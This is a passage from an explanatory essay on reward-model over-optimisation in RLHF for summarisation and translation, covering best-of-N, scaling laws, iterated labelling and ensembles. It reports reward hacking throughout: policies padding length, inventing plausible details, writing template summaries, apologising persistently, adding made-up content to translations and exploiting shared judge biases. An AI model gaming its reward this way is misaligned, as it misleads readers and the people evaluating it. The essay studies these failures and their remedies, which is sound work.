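where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden parts, $L_{\max}$ is a length limit and $\lambda$ is the price of length. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a summary at the limit with a reconstruction score of 1.6 gets 1.1, while one half as long with a score of 1.5 gets 1.25. Without the penalty, the best strategy would often be to keep nearly everything. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also describes an explicit reward for length, together with one for covering the same topics as the source documents.

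*MaxIM* (2026) argues that rewarding summaries only for usefulness can encourage a policy to make up plausible details, because details that tend to go with a later outcome can help to predict it. If most customers who cancel a contract have complained about the price, a summary could improve predictions of cancellation by mentioning such a complaint, whether or not the customer made one. To counter this, the paper proposes adding a term that rewards summaries for depending on the text they summarise.

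We have less evidence that readers prefer summaries from policies trained on these newer rewards than we have for the policies of 2019 and 2020. The topic-guided study used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and the study of LLM-generated feedback used mostly automatic evaluation because detailed human assessment was too expensive. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters had difficulty judging summaries, even those that overlapped little with human-written ones. If similar models supply both the reward and the evaluation, a summariser can score higher on both by matching their shared preferences, without becoming more useful to readers.

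## What happens when a policy optimises its reward too far?

A learned reward works better than ROUGE only up to a point. If training continues past that point, the reward keeps rising but readers like the summaries less and less. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### How the errors take over

Suppose the labelled summaries have 20 to 50 words, and readers usually prefer the longer ones because they cover more. The reward model learns to give longer summaries more reward, which is roughly right in that range. The policy samples summaries of various lengths, and training makes the longer ones more probable. After many updates, it writes 90-word summaries, longer than any the labellers judged. The reward model still gives more reward for each extra word, although a reader would now see padding. Nobody notices during training because no readers check the policy's summaries.

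This can happen even with a good reward model. As the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, a reward can be accurate on average over the labelled comparisons while optimisation concentrates on outputs that it scores far too highly. Agreement with labellers on ordinary summaries therefore doesn't show how far a policy can safely optimise that reward.

Random error alone would do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normal with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with reward $\hat x$ is

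$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat x.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, a summary with a reward of 2 has an expected quality of 1.6. Expected quality still rises with reward, so this noise alone can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the kind of error in the length example, where a pattern in the training data doesn't hold outside that data.

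### Policies trained at several KL penalties

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies on an earlier version of their reward model with different values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, then asking labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, human preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

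A policy moves much further from the supervised summariser when the coefficient $\beta$ is smaller. With this reward model, the KL divergence from the summariser was 3.8 at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. One policy in the test reached 250. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum in this task, that is 5.2 per token, which makes the policy's typical token about 180 times as probable as it was under the supervised summariser. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which had a divergence of 14, the factor is about 1.3.

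The paper's appendix shows summaries written by the policy at 250. One post is by a 28-year-old man who would like to learn gymnastics. Its summary starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with a complaint about the effect on his progress, and ends with swearing and a plea for help. The summaries of quite different posts follow nearly the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the writer wants it to change, "pls halp".

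Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. I think the template makes some sense as an exaggeration of what labellers liked. Most of the posts ask for advice, and a good summary says who is causing the problem, what harm it does, what the writer has tried and what help they want. The policy put all of these into every summary, whether or not the post contained them.

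### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling optimises a reward without training a policy, by drawing $N$ summaries from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ optimises the reward more strongly.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Rank all possible summaries of a text by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the starting model's summaries that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random summary, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. The divergence is the average of the log of that density,

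$$\log N + (N-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\Big) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 64$ this gives $4.16 - 0.98 = 3.2$, and for $N = 2{,}048$ it gives 6.6.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a model can produce just two outputs, each with probability one half. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, its value when the better output is certain, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the $N$ samples, which is usually a reasonable assumption for summaries of a few dozen words.

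Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with learned rewards. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected among them by ROUGE, by either of their two final reward models, or by an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters of the data. Labellers liked even the best ROUGE selections substantially less than those made with the learned rewards. Selection by ROUGE also peaked at a smaller $N$ than selection by any of the three reward models, and got worse much faster after its peak.

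Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the different units of ROUGE and the reward models don't affect the result. The test covers only fairly mild optimisation, though, because even with the largest $N$, best-of-N can't pick a summary that the supervised model would almost never write. The gymnastics summary came from reinforcement learning, not best-of-N.

At the same average reward, labellers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had a much higher KL divergence from the starting model. The same divergence, such as 10, can therefore mean much more optimisation with best-of-N than with PPO.

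### Scaling laws

Tracing such curves with human labels is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the proxies and measured what happened to the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves fit

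$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, and falls back to its starting value when the divergence reaches 25.

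Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula is less certain, and it can't hold for very small $d$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't help at all. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

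More surprisingly, the gold reward in these experiments depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty. A penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They found no clean formula for the number of comparisons. The theory of Aouad and colleagues provides one, a bound that grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. It also indicates when to stop optimising. The amount by which a policy can usefully diverge grows like $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that an output is a suitable answer to a given prompt. Beyond that, the comparisons can't support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting errors.

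For 64,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the bound stops growing at a divergence of about 12. Eight times as many comparisons would raise this by only about 2. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18, which are of the same order of magnitude. I wouldn't give this agreement much weight, because nobody knows $p$ for summaries and PPO uses divergence less efficiently than the theory assumes.

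### Over-optimisation in newer methods

Over-optimisation still occurs. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4-judged win rates well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates seem better established than the exact formula.

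*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

### Fresh labels

If the problem is that the policy's outputs fall outside the range of the labelled data, an obvious remedy is to label the new outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single step. The second round therefore adds $0.69\beta d$, but the fourth adds only $0.29\beta d$.

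Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on chat instructions, again with a large reward model in place of people. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round, though improvements levelled off after three, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tested.

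Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. This result combines the effect of newer labels with the effect of having more of them, since by the fourth round there were four times as many. But a reward model trained only on the newest batch, which was no larger than the first, also prevented the collapse. Labels on the policy's current output therefore help even when there aren't more of them.

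Restarting each round from the supervised model was also the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often didn't recover, even with a better reward model. If a policy starts writing phrases like "pls halp" in its summaries, it is probably better to go back to the supervised model than to try to fix the policy with more training.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose five models score an off-topic summary at 3.0, −0.2, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.8. A policy trained on the first model would learn to write such summaries. The median is −0.5, so a policy trained on the median wouldn't.

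*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for the artificial setting of Gao and colleagues. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested it with human labels, including the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. For each model size, they pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times to produce 25 reward models.

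The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made the models' rankings of summaries diverge further. This is good evidence that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will behave when a policy is trained against it.

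Ensembles of reward models gave better policies than single reward models, and they worked better when their members differed in pre-training and not just in fine-tuning. The judges were a larger reward model and a prompted language model, not people. Even the best ensembles didn't stop every form of exploitation, because all five members sometimes made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that averaging more models removes their independent errors, but if they share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best under the biased reward.

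Wolf and colleagues also tried an ensemble that took less compute, using the reward models from successive rounds. With small reward models, it did no better than the latest model alone. With larger ones, it did almost as well as training on all the labels.

### Penalties for known errors

Over-optimised policies often write too much, but correcting for length didn't cure over-optimisation in the experiments with direct training on comparisons. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, and may have made over-optimisation worse. Perhaps the policies exploited other features instead.

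Penalties can work very well when a few specific errors cause most of the damage. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation systems using existing models that predict human quality scores as the reward. One of these models gave a reward of 2.84 to a correct translation of a title about drinking whisky, 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English.

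Such errors were rare at first. But at each step the system learned from the best of eight candidates, so once an error got a high reward, it spread. In three of four settings, the reward rose while BLEURT, another automatic measure of quality, fell. A rule that rejects any candidate in the wrong language or of an implausible length fixed this. The table shows the worst case, a smaller system translating between languages with little training data.

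| Training | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Learned reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| Learned reward with the rule | 79.3 | 65.9 |

COMET compares a translation with a reference, and its score rose in the second row although many of the translations were in the wrong language. An automatic metric can therefore miss over-optimisation entirely. Human comparisons by He and colleagues also confirmed the improvements from the rule. But the most important error in summaries is made-up content, which they warn is harder to detect and which the rule doesn't catch.

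### Does the kind of label matter?

The translation rewards in that experiment came from human scores of single translations, so ratings don't prevent over-optimisation. We don't know whether they make it milder or worse than comparisons do. Nobody seems to have collected both kinds of label for the same outputs, optimised a reward learned from each until quality fell, and asked people about the results. Bansal and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward with best-of-64 sampling, but that gives a divergence of at most 3.2, which is probably too little to show a difference.

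*Helping or Herding?* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of feedback for summaries. Policies trained on a reward learned from the Reddit comparisons wrote summaries that were too long, while those trained on a factuality reward learned from labels on single items wrote summaries that were too short. The difference in criteria is enough to explain this, since a shorter summary makes fewer claims that could be false.

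*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that regression beat Bradley–Terry training by a large margin across many language models, though by much less with the stronger ones. These results come from fixed benchmarks, which can't establish which method is better for training a policy, since the 25 Reddit reward models had nearly equal accuracy but behaved differently.

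The rest of this section is based on reasoning rather than experiments. The most obvious difference is that only the rating scale has a maximum. When readers agree on which of two summaries is better, widening the gap between the scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss a little further, while the regression loss penalises any prediction above the maximum rating. One might therefore expect rewards learned from ratings to favour extreme outputs less.

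The regression loss keeps predicted ratings within the rating scale only on labelled summaries. Suppose summaries of 20 words have an average rating of 3 and summaries of 40 words an average of 4, on a five-point scale. A model that extends this trend as a straight line predicts 12 for a summary of 200 words. The developer has to impose the limit, for instance by capping rewards at 5, so that the policy in this example gains nothing by writing more than 60 words. A cap doesn't correct the reward for a bad summary that wrongly scores 5.

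Comparison scores can be limited too, but a single cap would be strict for some articles and loose for others because the scores' level is arbitrary for each text. A developer could instead subtract the score of a reference summary of the same text and apply the logistic function. The reward is then the predicted probability that a reader prefers the summary to the reference. Raising the gap from 1 to 3 increases that probability from 0.73 to 0.95, but raising it from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.05, so the policy gains little by pursuing extreme scores.

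Both kinds of label also give the least information about the very best summaries, which are the ones the policy is trained to produce. Ratings bunch at the top mark, and comparisons measure large gaps badly. At a reward gap of 5, the worse summary wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward. It also questions whether a true numerical reward exists if people only ever make comparisons.

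None of this affects best-of-N, because the logistic function doesn't change the order of the summaries. The missing experiment could therefore compare rewards from the two kinds of label under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. If they over-optimise differently under best-of-N, the two reward models must rank summaries differently. If they differ only under reinforcement learning, the likely cause is the size of the scores, which a developer can change without collecting new labels.
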